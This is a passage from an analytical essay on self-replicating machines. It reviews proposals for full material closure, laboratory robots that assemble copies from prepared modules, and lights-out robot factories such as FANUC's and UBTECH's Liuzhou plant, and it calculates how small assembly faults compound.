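Humanoid production overall continued despite the controls. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the newsletter evidenceengineering, reports that the Chinese company UBTECH shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, 22 times as many as the year before. It also lists magnets, actuators and gearboxes as the limits on a new production line in the Chinese city of Foshan. Export controls are unlikely to be the cause there, because the line is inside China, so magnets can apparently be in short supply even where nobody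 is withholding them.

### The dispute over full closure

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is among the most optimistic about closing the remaining gaps. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) writes that his group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print circuits for neural networks, which are networks of simple units that pass signals to one another. Both would use materials found on the Moon and asteroids. His earlier paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, concluded that self-replicating machines are "within reach".

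His best argument is that a replicator does not have to reproduce modern industry. It can use simpler parts that do the same job less well. A 3D printer can replace many specialised tools, and the factory can do without a warehouse if the printer makes parts only when they are needed. The NASA team's figures support this approach, since a machine built from 18 elements needs far less raw material than one built from 84.

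A replicator without AI should also be able to use simpler electronics. Machine tools ran fixed programs from punched paper tape before microchips existed. A replicator that only repeats such programs may not need the advanced chips that today's most capable AI systems depend on. Leaving out the AI therefore makes it easier for the replicator to make all its own parts, but harder for it to handle faults.

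Crude electronics are bulky and have little memory, however. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes instead of chips. It weighed around 27 tonnes, more than a quarter of the weight of NASA's seed, and its working memory held only 20 numbers of ten digits each. Better designs would be much smaller, but they would still be a problem for a replicator that needed to recognise parts by sight or control many robots at once.

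Ellery's evidence also falls well short of supporting his title. A printed motor is only one component, and the method for printing circuits has not yet produced a working controller. His group would still have to make the materials from soil, print the printer's own parts and assemble the whole machine. Nobody has done this in the four years since he called replication imminent.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a more gradual approach, which starts with a set of machines that cannot replicate and has each generation build a more capable one. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled from Earth.

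The second generation of machines would be worse than the first. They would have to be made from crude alloys, which would make them two and a half times as heavy. Later generations would improve as the factory learned to make better metals, plastics and electronics. Under the plan, the Moon would supply 90 per cent of the electronics in the third generation, 95 per cent in the fourth, 99 per cent in the fifth and all of it in the sixth. In total, Earth would send 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment, depending on how fast the industry grew.

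This plan avoids having to fit a complete industry into the first shipment. It also addresses the problem of vitamin parts. When Metzger and colleagues ran their model without any chip-making on the Moon, the mass of imports grew exponentially, and they concluded that even the tiny chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. They considered partial closure a good way to start, but thought that an industry that keeps doubling has to reach full closure.

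The weak point of the team's spreadsheet model is that its percentages for electronics are only targets. The model calculates what would follow if each generation met its target, but it does not include a way to build a chip factory on the Moon. Production could also be slow, because the 3D printers on sale at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour. At that rate, a generation might take ten years to build the next. The team suggested printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which would be faster.

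The plan also depends on people and AI. Operators on Earth would guide the first robots, and later generations would have to learn from experience. The team expected these later robots to build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as human workers build them on Earth. If the team is right, the most detailed plan for full closure would produce replicators that have AI, or at least needed it to get started.

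The strongest recent objections come from a metallurgist. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published in July, argues that writers on space probes pass over the hardest step when they say that a probe "mines local material and builds a copy". He raises four problems:

- On Earth, concentrating ore usually relies on gravity, water or air, which an asteroid mostly lacks.
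- Smelting needs furnace linings, which themselves have to come out of a furnace.
- The last few per cent of parts are the hardest, and they include chips, bearings, sensors and even the plastic insulation on wires.
- Machines wear out, and so do the machines that repair them.

Marinko wrongly says that the NASA study assumed 90 to 96 per cent closure for its own factory. The study also included solutions to two of the problems he raises. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* proposes lining furnaces with alumina, a heat-resistant compound that the factory would extract from lunar soil, and insulating wire with spun basalt thread. The need for a furnace to make furnace linings is a less serious problem than it sounds, because the seed would arrive with a working furnace, which could make the lining for the next one.

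Readers who replied to Marinko also pointed out that some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, which need no smelting, and that others contain plenty of carbon for plastics. One reader agreed with him that semiconductors are by far the biggest hurdle.

These replies don't answer Marinko's best point. Proposals for self-replicating factories are usually diagrams of boxes joined by arrows, with labels such as "chemical processing". Marinko asks for a process flowsheet, which would give the quantity of every substance that enters and leaves each step, including losses. He knows of no study that provides one even for turning raw asteroid material into finished iron parts. Without one, nobody can tell whether a factory would recover enough of its acids and furnace linings to keep going or slowly run out of them.

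Several of these objections apply only in space. A replicator on Earth would have air, water, gravity, carbon and rich ores, as well as millions of tonnes of already refined scrap. It would still have to make or find its chips. It might take them from discarded phones and cars, but those chips come in thousands of types, often with software for a different job. A fixed program could use only the types its designer had planned for.

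## Robots that have built robots in the laboratory

In most experiments with robots that build robots, the researchers supply working parts, so the robot doesn't have to make them. It only has to collect the parts, join them and release the finished copy. How much such an experiment shows about self-replication depends on what the researchers supplied.

According to *More Recent Developments*, a history of self-reproducing machines since the 1960s, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called everything a replicator needs around it its *Rahmen*, German for "frame". The frame might include materials, energy, tools, finished parts and even the control program. A replicator is less autonomous if it needs a more elaborate frame. Zuse began building an assembly machine, the SRS72, but gave up in 1974, apparently before it worked.

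In 1957, the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger showed that copying can require very little machinery. They put loose wooden pieces in a tray and added two that were hooked together. When they shook the tray, loose pieces hooked together in the same way, but only if the first pair was present. But the pairs could do nothing except multiply, and only while somebody shook the tray.

### Copies from finished modules

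Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built a series of robots that copied themselves from a few prepared units, often made of LEGO. *Self-replicating robots for lunar development* (Chirikjian, Zhou and Suthakorn, 2002) presented a simple prototype and a plan for a factory on the Moon. According to *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017), the first robot worked by remote control, and fixtures in the assembly area helped it assemble the copy. A second robot could not copy itself directly, so it built intermediate machines that differed from it. Another robot, developed from the remote-controlled one, did many of the steps without an operator.

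Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003), in *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, then reported a robot that needed no operator, to their knowledge the first of its kind. It consisted of four units, which Freitas and Merkle list as a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. The robot put together a second set of the same four units. It was autonomous in the engineers' looser sense that nobody steered it during the run, though people had built the units and prepared its workspace.

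The best-known experiment came from Cornell University, where Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues published their self-copying cubes in *Nature* in 2005. Each cube was 10 centimetres across, with electromagnets on its faces, and could swivel along a diagonal cut. A robot was simply a stack of four cubes. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) describes how it made another:

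1. The stack bends over and sets one of its own cubes on the table.
2. The three cubes that remain pick up more cubes from "feeding stations" and add them to the new stack.
3. The new robot helps by standing itself up. It has to, because one robot cannot reach over another of the same height.

The robot built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, without AI. According to Protein's *First Self-Cloning Robot*, every cube contained a microprocessor with the same instructions, which determined how the cube moved based on its links to its neighbours. The copy therefore had all the equipment and instructions it needed to build another robot. But the robots drew their power through contacts in the table, and the experimenters had to refill the feeding stations. As The Engineer reported, the robots worked only in this limited laboratory environment.

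The Cornell group went on to automate part of the design work. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (Zyga, 2007) describes an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the better ones. The algorithm first searched for a flat arrangement of cubes that could reach the spare cubes around it, then for a series of movements that would turn the spares into a copy. It found three designs that could copy themselves completely. A designer therefore does not have to work out every self-copying robot by hand, although here people had designed the cubes and defined what counted as success.

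Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group experimented with modules that lie loose on the floor. Its "robot metabolism" work, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, used bars that can lengthen and shorten and have magnetic ends. Single bars crawled together into flat shapes, which then folded into a pyramid. One pyramid picked up another bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster downhill. A robot also helped other bars form a pyramid. People controlled the robots, and no robot both gathered a set of bars and released a copy of itself.

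*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular robot that built a copy of itself in October 2026. Each module has two hollow triangular segments, two motors, a battery, a small computer and ten magnets. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal". To reproduce, a seal moves around and docks with five spare modules, one at a time. The new modules, which are still flat, then fold into a second seal, and the two bodies twist against each other until the magnets joining them separate. The parent keeps all its original modules, so the researchers compare the process to budding rather than cell division.

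A human operator watched the floor, decided each move, and sent the seal one command at a time to step forward, turn left or turn right. The operator also judged by eye whether a module had docked. Only the separation followed a fixed program. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each of the two shapes and do not say how long either took. The offspring could turn when commanded, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether it can build another robot. They plan to replace the operator with sensors and automatic control.

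Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) aimed for robots that could build other things as well as robots. Their system, published in *Communications Engineering* in 2022, uses small lattice blocks that join together and pass on power and data. Robots made largely of the same blocks crawl over the growing structure like inchworms and place new blocks. The team built blocks and small robots to handle them, but used computer simulation for the more ambitious part, in which a swarm calculates when to build more robots, or larger ones, to finish a job sooner. Neil Gershenfeld, who led the work, said at the time that a fully autonomous self-replicating system was still years away.

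### Copying without a computer

All these robots, apart from the Penroses' wooden pieces, contain at least a microprocessor. Chirikjian's group also tried building robots without one. *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot that copies itself under the control of simple electronic components distributed among its parts. In the same year, the group described a robot with no memory that assembled seven subsystems into a copy. This kind of replication clearly doesn't require intelligence, since it can be done without a computer.

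The robot in the paper by Eno and colleagues needs a structured environment, as the paper's title indicates. A robot that follows a track and reaches each part at a fixed location does not have to recognise anything, because the people who laid the track decided in advance where the robot would go and where the parts would be.

An earlier experiment went furthest in separating the plan from the machine. Freitas and Merkle describe a circuit that the group built from transistors embedded in LEGO blocks. A conveyor belt fed code to the circuit one line at a time, and the circuit turned each line into one of seven movements of a robot arm. The arm fetched pieces from three feeders and assembled a copy of the circuit and its code. This resembles von Neumann's scheme, in which a machine both follows its plan and copies it. But the system copied only the circuit and the code, so most of the machinery,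 including the arm and the conveyor, belonged to what Zuse called the frame.

Chirikjian's group wanted to control its lunar robots with relays and vacuum tubes to avoid making microchips on the Moon. In 2004 it also tested whether a robot's motor could be made from molten metal and shapes that a factory could cast. The test used substitute materials and produced a single component, not a robot.

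Simple parts can also assemble correctly from a disordered state if they can identify one another. In 2005, Saul Griffith and two colleagues at MIT put electronic tiles on an air table, where they drifted and collided at random. A short string of tiles could copy itself because each tile checked its neighbours and held on only to a tile of the right type. Nobody had to steer the tiles or lay them out. However, the tiles depended on the table to move, and they copied a pattern rather than a robot that could do work.

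### Printing parts and gluing robots

The RepRap is a 3D printer that can print many of the mechanical parts for another RepRap. Its designers published the plans so that anyone could build one. The early models printed about half of their own parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. Owners bought the motors, electronics, heating elements and metal rods, and assembled the printer by hand. Jones and Straub (2017) write in *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* that building one requires "significant human involvement".

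People built thousands of RepRaps within a few years, far more than any other machine in this section, and each could print parts for the next. They multiplied in the way Butler described, with people helping them reproduce as bees help flowers. The printer follows a fixed program and contains no AI. Without its owner's help, it can print plastic brackets but can't make another printer.

Robots can also assemble other robots without being able to copy themselves. In the mid-1990s, students and professors in Massachusetts built a computer-controlled factory from LEGO that assembled LEGO cars in seven steps. Freitas and Merkle point out that the factory handled the same kind of parts it was made of but could not build another factory.

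*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a "mother robot", an industrial arm that built small crawling robots and tested them. The arm had a store of plain wooden cubes and motorised cubes that each had a battery and controller. It picked cubes from known positions, turned them and stuck them together with hot glue. It then placed the finished robot in an arena, where cameras measured how far the robot crawled in four or eight seconds.

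An evolutionary algorithm produced each new generation of ten designs by keeping the instructions for the fastest robots and changing or combining others at random. Over five experiments of ten generations each, the arm built and tested 500 designs. In one experiment, the average speed of the three fastest robots rose from 2.8 centimetres per second in the first generation to 6.7 in the last. About 96 per cent of construction attempts succeeded.

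The algorithm improved the designs and produced shapes that nobody had drawn, but it used fixed rules to change the instructions and score the results, so it would not count as AI in the sense used here. The arm did not adapt to problems while building, because the main computer just sent it one command after another.

The mother robot, an arm that built small crawling robots, needed human help. After each test, someone took the crawler apart by hand and removed the glue. In the last experiment, an operator also held unstable crawlers upright during construction and switched off motors that might jam. That experiment produced the greatest variety of shapes and the highest final speed, 7.2 centimetres per second. The crawlers could not build anything, so each "generation" was a new batch made by the same arm.

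These robots had at most a few cubes, which lay in known positions. A success rate of 96 per cent would be too low for a complicated replicator. If copying a maker took 100 assemblies, each with a 96 per cent chance of success, all 100 would succeed in fewer than 2 per cent of attempts, unless the maker could notice a bad assembly and repeat it.

### Copies made of living cells

Xenobots are clusters of living cells from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. The researchers who make them disagree about what to call them. In *Biological Robots*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, Sam Kriegman describes what they made as a "self-replicating robot", while Douglas Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" because it isn't a technical term.

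In 2021 the group showed that such clusters could make more clusters. The parent clusters swim in a dish using tiny beating hairs. When the researchers add thousands of loose stem cells, the clusters push some of them into heaps. The cells in a large enough heap stick together, grow hairs and begin to swim after about five days. *Mind the matter* describes the offspring as similar to their parents in form and abilities.

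With round clusters, replication usually lasted no more than two generations. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to test other shapes in simulation, and it found a C shape, which works a little like a snowplough. With C-shaped parents, replication continued for up to four generations. The software only searched for a good starting shape and had no control over the clusters in the dish, although news reports often said that AI had designed the xenobots.

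The xenobots completed more generations than most of the machines described here have demonstrated, and they did so without a controller or an assembly plan. But they built each generation by pushing together frog cells that they had not made. The researchers took these cells from frog embryos and had to provide a fresh supply for each generation. A frog cell is far more complicated than any module in a laboratory robot, and it already contains the machinery to stick to other cells and grow hairs.

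### What the machines were given and what they completed

| Machine | What it was given | What it produced | Control | Could the offspring build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins robot, 2003 | Four finished units | A working copy | Program on board, no AI | Equipped to |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Finished cubes at fixed stations, power from the table | A working copy | Fixed instructions, no AI | Equipped to |
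| Johns Hopkins robot without a computer, 2007 | Parts with simple electronics, in structured surroundings | A copy | Simple circuits, no AI | Equipped to |
| RepRap | Plastic, plus bought motors and electronics | About half the parts for a copy | Fixed program, with people doing the assembly | Yes, once people had assembled it |
| Mother robot, 2015 | Motorised and wooden cubes | Crawling robots of 500 designs | Evolutionary algorithm, with help from people | No |
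| Xenobots, 2021 | Loose living cells | New clusters | None | Yes, for up to four generations |
| MIT assemblers, 2022 | Lattice blocks | Structures in hardware, growing swarms in simulation | Planning software | Only in simulation |
| Columbia bars, 2025 | Magnetic bars | Larger robots | People | Not shown |
| Columbia seal, 2026 | Five scattered modules | A working copy | A person, plus a fixed program for separation | Equipped to, but not tested |

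Robots without AI can copy themselves from a few complex, ready-made modules. With simpler starting materials, they complete less of the copying process. A RepRap supplied with plastic makes about half of its own parts and does none of the assembly. Chirikjian's group, starting with castable shapes and molten metal, made only one component. None of these machines made a robot from soil, ore or scrap. The 2026 seal fits this pattern because its modules are already small, complete robots.

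*Evolution of Things* (2011) uses "self-replication" only for reproducing the basic elements, and calls everything short of that self-assembly. By that definition, no robot in the table replicates. The paper also says that nobody had solved the reproduction of basic elements, "even in principle". That seems too strong, because living cells do it and von Neumann had shown that the logic is sound, though doing it with motors and circuits remains unsolved.

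### How much of the work the surroundings do

In 2008, Kiju Lee, Matthew Moses and Chirikjian proposed a two-part measure of the difference between these cases. The first part compares the complexity of the whole robot with the complexity of the parts it starts from, so a robot that joins two finished halves scores low. The second measures how disordered those parts are, and the score is low if the robot finds every part in its proper place.

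Jones and Straub give the formula for the first part, the degree of self-replication, as

D = (C_min / C_max) × (C_total / C_ave) × (1 / C_ave)

where C_min and C_max are the complexities of the simplest and most complex parts, C_total is the sum for all parts and C_ave is their average. The first factor is highest when all the parts are equally complex. The second equals the number of parts, and the third is higher when the parts are simple. Complexity can mean several things, such as the number of components in a part or the number of steps needed to make it. Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, counted active elements when they described a robot that built a copy from six subsystems.

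Chirikjian (2022) uses a simpler version in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, dividing the complexity of the whole system by the complexity of a part. If the parts vary widely, he recommends using the most complex one. He suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions and the artificial replicators built so far in the tens or hundreds.

The Cornell robot consists of four identical cubes, so it scores 4 on the simpler version of the measure. The Columbia seal consists of five identical modules and scores 5, so the score changed little over two decades of work.

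Suppose the seal had to build its offspring from the components inside the modules. Leaving out gears, covers and screws, each module has 16 components: two segments, two motors, a battery, a small computer and ten magnets. Five modules have 80. If every component counts as equally complex, the score rises from 5 to 80. But the small computer is far more complex than a magnet. If each computer counts as 1,000 and every other component as 1, the whole robot comes to 5,075 and the score is only about 5.1. The robot would have sixteen times as many pieces to assemble, but its score would barely rise because people would still have supplied nearly all the complexity in the five computers.

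Under the original formula, the same numbers would even give a score about three quarters lower, because the parts would be so unequal. This explains why Eno and colleagues got rid of the microprocessor. They note that using simple electronic components makes it possible to divide the robot more evenly into simpler parts.

The second part of the measure uses entropy, which expresses disorder as the amount of information needed to specify where the parts are. If a part can be in any of N equally likely positions, its entropy is log₂ N bits. A cube that is always in the same position at the same feeding station has zero entropy, because N is 1.

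The seal's five spare modules lay scattered. For illustration, if each could be on any of 100 squares of floor and point in any of 12 directions, it would have 1,200 possible placements. Specifying one would take about 10 bits, and specifying all five would take about 51. Either end of a module can dock with any other module, so one that points backwards is as good as one that points forwards. This leaves 600 distinct placements for each module and lowers the total to about 46 bits. Chirikjian recommends symmetrical parts because there are fewer wrong ways to put them together.

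The seal therefore coped with much more disorder than the Cornell cubes did, but its human operator did most of the perceiving and deciding. The measure covers only how hard the task is, not who performs it. The Cornell robot did all the assembly because the experimenters had put the cubes where its program expected them, whereas the Columbia experimenters left the modules lying about and then had to steer. To show that a robot without AI can copy itself in disordered surroundings, an experiment would have to use neither pre-positioned parts nor a human operator.

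Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer whose proposal Freitas and Merkle describe, suggested getting there by stages. Researchers would start with a few complicated parts in orderly surroundings. Each time the robot succeeded, they would double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each and make the surroundings less orderly. Thirteen doublings from four parts would give 32,768, about the number that Kemeny considered the minimum for a machine like von Neumann's. The Johns Hopkins robots went from four subsystems in 2003 to seven in 2007, not quite one doubling, although some of the parts also became simpler.

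## Robot factories today, and the difference between automated and autonomous

Robots in laboratories have copied themselves a few times from a few modules. Factories make robots by the thousand, and robots do much of the work in some of these factories. Some robot companies use their own robots on the production line, which is as close as industry comes to self-replication.

### FANUC's unattended factories

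FANUC, a Japanese company, makes industrial robot arms, machine tools and the electronics that control them. It is the usual example of "lights-out" manufacturing, in which a factory can run in the dark because nobody is inside. According to AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), FANUC has worked this way since 2001, builds about 50 robots a day and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. RCR Wireless' *Lights out manufacturing and its impact on society* attributes the 30-day figure to a 2003 CNN report.

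These figures are probably out of date. When FANUC completed its 750,000th robot in 2021, the International Federation of Robotics reported that the company was making about 8,000 a month, or more than 260 a day. The figure of 50 a day must be older or describe only part of the company's production, and the 30-day figure may be just as old.

In *Direct input and output system*, Kusuda (2008) explains how FANUC's factories could keep producing unattended for 720 hours (30 days). Kusuda interviewed Tetsuro Mori, who created the system that moved materials around the factories, and found that other reports had credited the intelligent robots and overlooked this system. A machine tool can cut metal without an operator only while something brings it metal and takes the finished parts away.

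In its company profile, FANUC (2025) writes that large numbers of its robots build robots in automated assembly systems, and that the finished robots travel automatically to a test area. Its machining factory can run unattended "for long hours", including nights and weekends, but the profile does not repeat the earlier claim of 30 days.

In 2021, FANUC announced that it could produce 11,000 robots a month in "fully automated factories". But people still work in some of the factories that supply the robot lines. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes how workers and robots together assemble the heavy parts of the ROBOSHOT, a plastic-moulding machine. FANUC uses ROBOSHOTs to make plastic parts for its robots. So even if no one touches a robot on the assembly line, it contains parts made by a machine that people helped to build.

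FANUC makes much of its own hardware, including motors, castings and sheet-metal cabinets, but its list of factories includes no steel mill, bearing factory or chip plant. The company and its subsidiaries had 10,113 employees in March 2025.

Yaskawa, another Japanese robot company, has a newer plant in Kitakyushu. Yaskawa's *ロボット第5工場* ("Robot Plant No. 5", 2026) says the plant makes robots and motors using many of the company's own robots and motors. The plant went into full operation in July 2026, according to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots*. Some of its robots can plan their actions from broad instructions, so they have AI in the sense used here.

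### What the Liuzhou figures mean

On 12 September 2026, UBTECH started production at a humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou, in southern China. The factory covers 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTECH advertises the factory as "robots building robots".

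*İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that the factory's capacity and its rate of one robot every ten minutes are design targets, and that no humanoid assembles another from start to finish. UBTECH's wheeled Cruzr robots unload materials and carry them to the workstations, while robot arms, special-purpose machines and people do most of the precise assembly. At some stations, arms help workers tighten screws, according to *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, a report by the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức.

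The slogan is partly true, because the plant makes Cruzr robots and uses them to carry materials. But a Cruzr could not build another Cruzr by itself. The plant's main products are humanoids and wheeled robots, so to build a second plant it would have to get more robot arms, rotating workbenches and driverless forklifts from elsewhere.

At one robot every ten minutes, the line would take 1,667 hours to make 10,000 robots, its annual target. That is 19 per cent of the year, or about one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days, so the plant could meet the target without running unattended through the night. If it ran day and night at the same pace, it would make more than 52,000 robots a year.

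The interval between finished robots is also not the time it takes to build one, because the plant works on many robots at once. Each robot at Liuzhou spends more than four hours in testing alone, so at a rate of one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 must be in testing at any moment. If a robot took 20 hours from first part to final inspection, the plant would have about 120 in progress.

Sales may limit production before the machinery does. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. At its planned pace, the new line could make that many in 154 hours.

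Other companies have similar plans. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has had its own production line for humanoids since September 2026. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory called BotQ, whose first line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said its humanoids would help build others. Such announcements are evidence of what a company intends, but they don't establish how many robots it makes or how much of the assembly its robots do.

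### Who does the other jobs

A company can describe its assembly line as fully automated and still rely on people for most of the work around it. That work includes at least eight jobs:

- **Design.** Engineers design both the robots and the factory. For Liuzhou, UBTECH and the German company Siemens built a virtual copy of the workshop so that they could test the layout in simulation.
- **Set-up.** People install the machines and program them for each task. von Drigalski, Nakashima and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing Automated Assembly*, put hardware at only 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of installing a robot system. AI is starting to help. FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026) describes software that turns an operator's spoken instructions into a program, but the operator still has to know what the robot should do.
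- **Tool changes.** Many machine tools can swap a worn drill for a fresh one from their own rack. People normally keep the rack stocked.
- **Fault recovery.** Machines can handle faults that a programmer anticipated. For the rest, Siemens describes lights-out factories in which people watch from a distance, receive alerts and step in.
- **Repair.** Technicians do most of it. FANUC offers more than 16,000 kinds of repair, keeps over 3 million spare parts in stock and has more than 280 service locations around the world.
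- **Parts supply.** Robots move parts around inside the plant, but other companies make many of those parts and deliver them. Pang Jianxin, a vice-president of UBTECH, said that mass production was inseparable from China's supply chain, as Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți* reports.
- **Power.** FANUC has solar panels with a capacity of 8.6 megawatts. They produce nothing at night, when some of its unattended machining takes place, so that work needs stored energy or a power grid that people maintain.
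- **Building the next plant.** People plan it, pay for it and build it. In March 2026, FANUC America (2026) announced a new building in Michigan for completion in late 2027, and expected it to add 225 jobs.

A plant is autonomous if machines can do every job on this list without people, and otherwise it is only automated. None of the factories described here is close to autonomous.

Another way to apply the test is to ask how long a factory would keep running if everyone left and all supplies stopped, which would hardly affect a weed growing in the car park. The answer is probably less than FANUC's 30 days, the longest claim among these factories, because that claim was for a factory with grid electricity and technicians on call.

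A replicator could do without some of these jobs. If its design is good enough, its offspring can use the same plans. A fixed program can change tools on a schedule, and it can handle set-up if every new factory is identical and stands on similar ground. Supplying every part and enough power would be extremely difficult, for the reasons given earlier, but the work would be largely repetitive once a system could do it.

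Faults don't follow a schedule and can take forms nobody anticipated, so handling them is the hardest job to turn into a routine for a machine without AI. A replicator that could make all its own parts would still stop at the first fault it could not handle.

### How small faults add up

Suppose that every step in building a machine succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and that one failure ruins the whole machine. The chance that n steps in a row succeed is 0.999ⁿ. That gives 37 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 0.005 per cent for 10,000. The result depends heavily on how often a step fails:

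| Failures per step | Chance that 1,000 steps succeed | Chance that 10,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004 per cent | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

A replicator could throw away its failures and start again. If one step in 1,000 fails, it would need on average fewer than three attempts to complete a machine that takes 1,000 steps to build, and about 22,000 attempts to complete one that takes 10,000.

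If a maker wears out after ten attempts, one attempt in ten has to produce a working maker to keep the population steady. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a maker can take no more than about 2,300 steps to build. A UBTECH humanoid has more than 2,000 screws, so tightening them would take up nearly all of those steps.

These calculations assume that a fault spoils only the copy. A loose part could also jam the maker, which would then lose its remaining attempts. But many faults in a real factory are harmless or easy to correct, so the table applies only to faults that no person or machine corrects.

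### Four ways to deal with faults

Engineers can prevent many faults by controlling the surroundings. At its machining factory, FANUC monitors the temperature, lighting and mist in the air, as well as small changes in the accuracy of its machines. Such control can work very well. A machine that performs one operation a minute will complete 43,200 in 30 days. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing them all without stopping, it must have fewer than one serious fault in 400,000 operations. A factory with many machines can tolerate a higher fault rate per machine, because it can keep running when a few of them stop.

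A replicator would have to build and maintain the equipment that controls its surroundings. It would also have to stay inside, because a machine that leaves its building to look for scrap has to deal with rain, mud and whatever else is on the ground.

Scripted retries are cheaper. An electric screwdriver can measure the turning force, detect that a screw has gone in crooked, back it out and try again, all without AI. If retries correct nine out of ten failures, they move the machine down one row in the table, which raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37 to 90 per cent.

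Yaskawa has reported an improvement of about this size. According to Fukuoka Now, automatic retries at its new plant raised the success rate for fastening screws from 99 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. This is the company's own figure and covers a single task. Yaskawa's robots have AI, but the figure does not show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much a fixed routine could have achieved.

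Suppose robots, rather than workers, drove the 2,000 screws in a humanoid. If they succeeded 99 per cent of the time, about 20 screws in each humanoid would fail. At 99.9 per cent, about two would fail, and only about one humanoid in seven would have no failures. Even at that higher rate, a line that finished a humanoid every ten minutes would have a screw fail every five minutes on average. A worker nearby could easily deal with these failures, but an unattended line would need some other way to handle each one.

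Retries help most when failures are due to chance. If failures were entirely random, a second attempt would raise a 99 per cent success rate to 99.99 per cent. But if the thread in a hole is damaged, every screw will fail there, and repeated attempts may make the damage worse. The programmer can add a rule to discard the part after three attempts, and another for when the bin of discarded parts is full, but sooner or later a situation will arise that the rules don't cover.

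Factories therefore still rely on people. *Working Without Workers*, an older press article that survives on a mailing list, describes a company that left its machines running overnight. In the morning the staff "found things all over the floor", and the damage wiped out the quarter's profit. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates the real danger that a machine may not recognise a fault and may make it worse by carrying on, when a person would probably have stopped the machine.

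In the same article, Steve Ward, a manager at IBM, said the company once expected to assemble products such as printers without people, but found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". General Motors had a similar experience when it tried to build a lights-out factory with FANUC's help in the 1980s. In the trade magazine Assembly, an industry specialist named de Boer says that removing the last 30 per cent of human operators is inherently expensive.

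These companies stopped automating because it was cheaper to keep some workers, so their decisions do not prove that full automation is impossible. Falling costs could change those decisions. But they suggest that the jobs people still do are much harder to automate than the ones machines already do. Automating 70 per cent of a factory may therefore take far less than 70 per cent of the work needed to make it run without people.

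AI could in principle replace those people, but the evidence from factories is still limited. In November 2025, Figure said its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours. The target was to place more than 99 per cent of the parts correctly. A robot that met this target could still misplace nearly 900 of 90,000 parts, or roughly one every hour and a half. The task was also much simpler than assembling a robot.

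There is even less evidence on robots repairing other robots. In July 2025, UBTECH presented the Walker S2, a humanoid that can change its own battery, which helps it run day and night. But the battery is designed to be removed and is always in the same place. A robot replacing a cracked gear inside another robot's elbow would have to find the fault, open the joint, remove the broken pieces and check that nothing else was damaged. FANUC's 16,000 kinds of repair give some idea of how many such procedures a single company's products need.

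AI may improve quickly at these tasks, but that would not help a replicator that has no AI. It could rely only on controlled surroundings, scripted retries and spare copies. It would have the best chance if it were simple to build and operated in a highly predictable place, unlike a humanoid robot in a scrapyard, which would be close to the worst case.

### Does American industry already replicate itself?

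Friedman's argument from American industry seems to avoid these difficulties. He observed that the factories of the United States can together make more factories, and concluded that full closure must be possible. If a whole economy already reproduces itself, an autonomous replicator might need only a smaller version of it.

The obvious objection is that the economy needs people to run the factories, repair them and decide what to build. Freitas and Merkle discuss a version of this objection about human reproduction. If people stopped having children, the workforce would eventually die out and the factories would stop, so the economy depends on workers it does not manufacture.

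One of Freitas and Merkle's two replies is that future medicine might abolish ageing, in which case a fixed group of people who had no children could run the factories indefinitely. This would remove the need for children, but people would still be running the factories. It also relies on a medical advance that nobody has made.

They also reply that an economy that produces all of its own structure is properly called self-replicating, whether people control it or it is fully autonomous. This is reasonable as a definition, and it fits Butler's view of clover and its bees. Friedman specified that his proof concerned factories that people operate.

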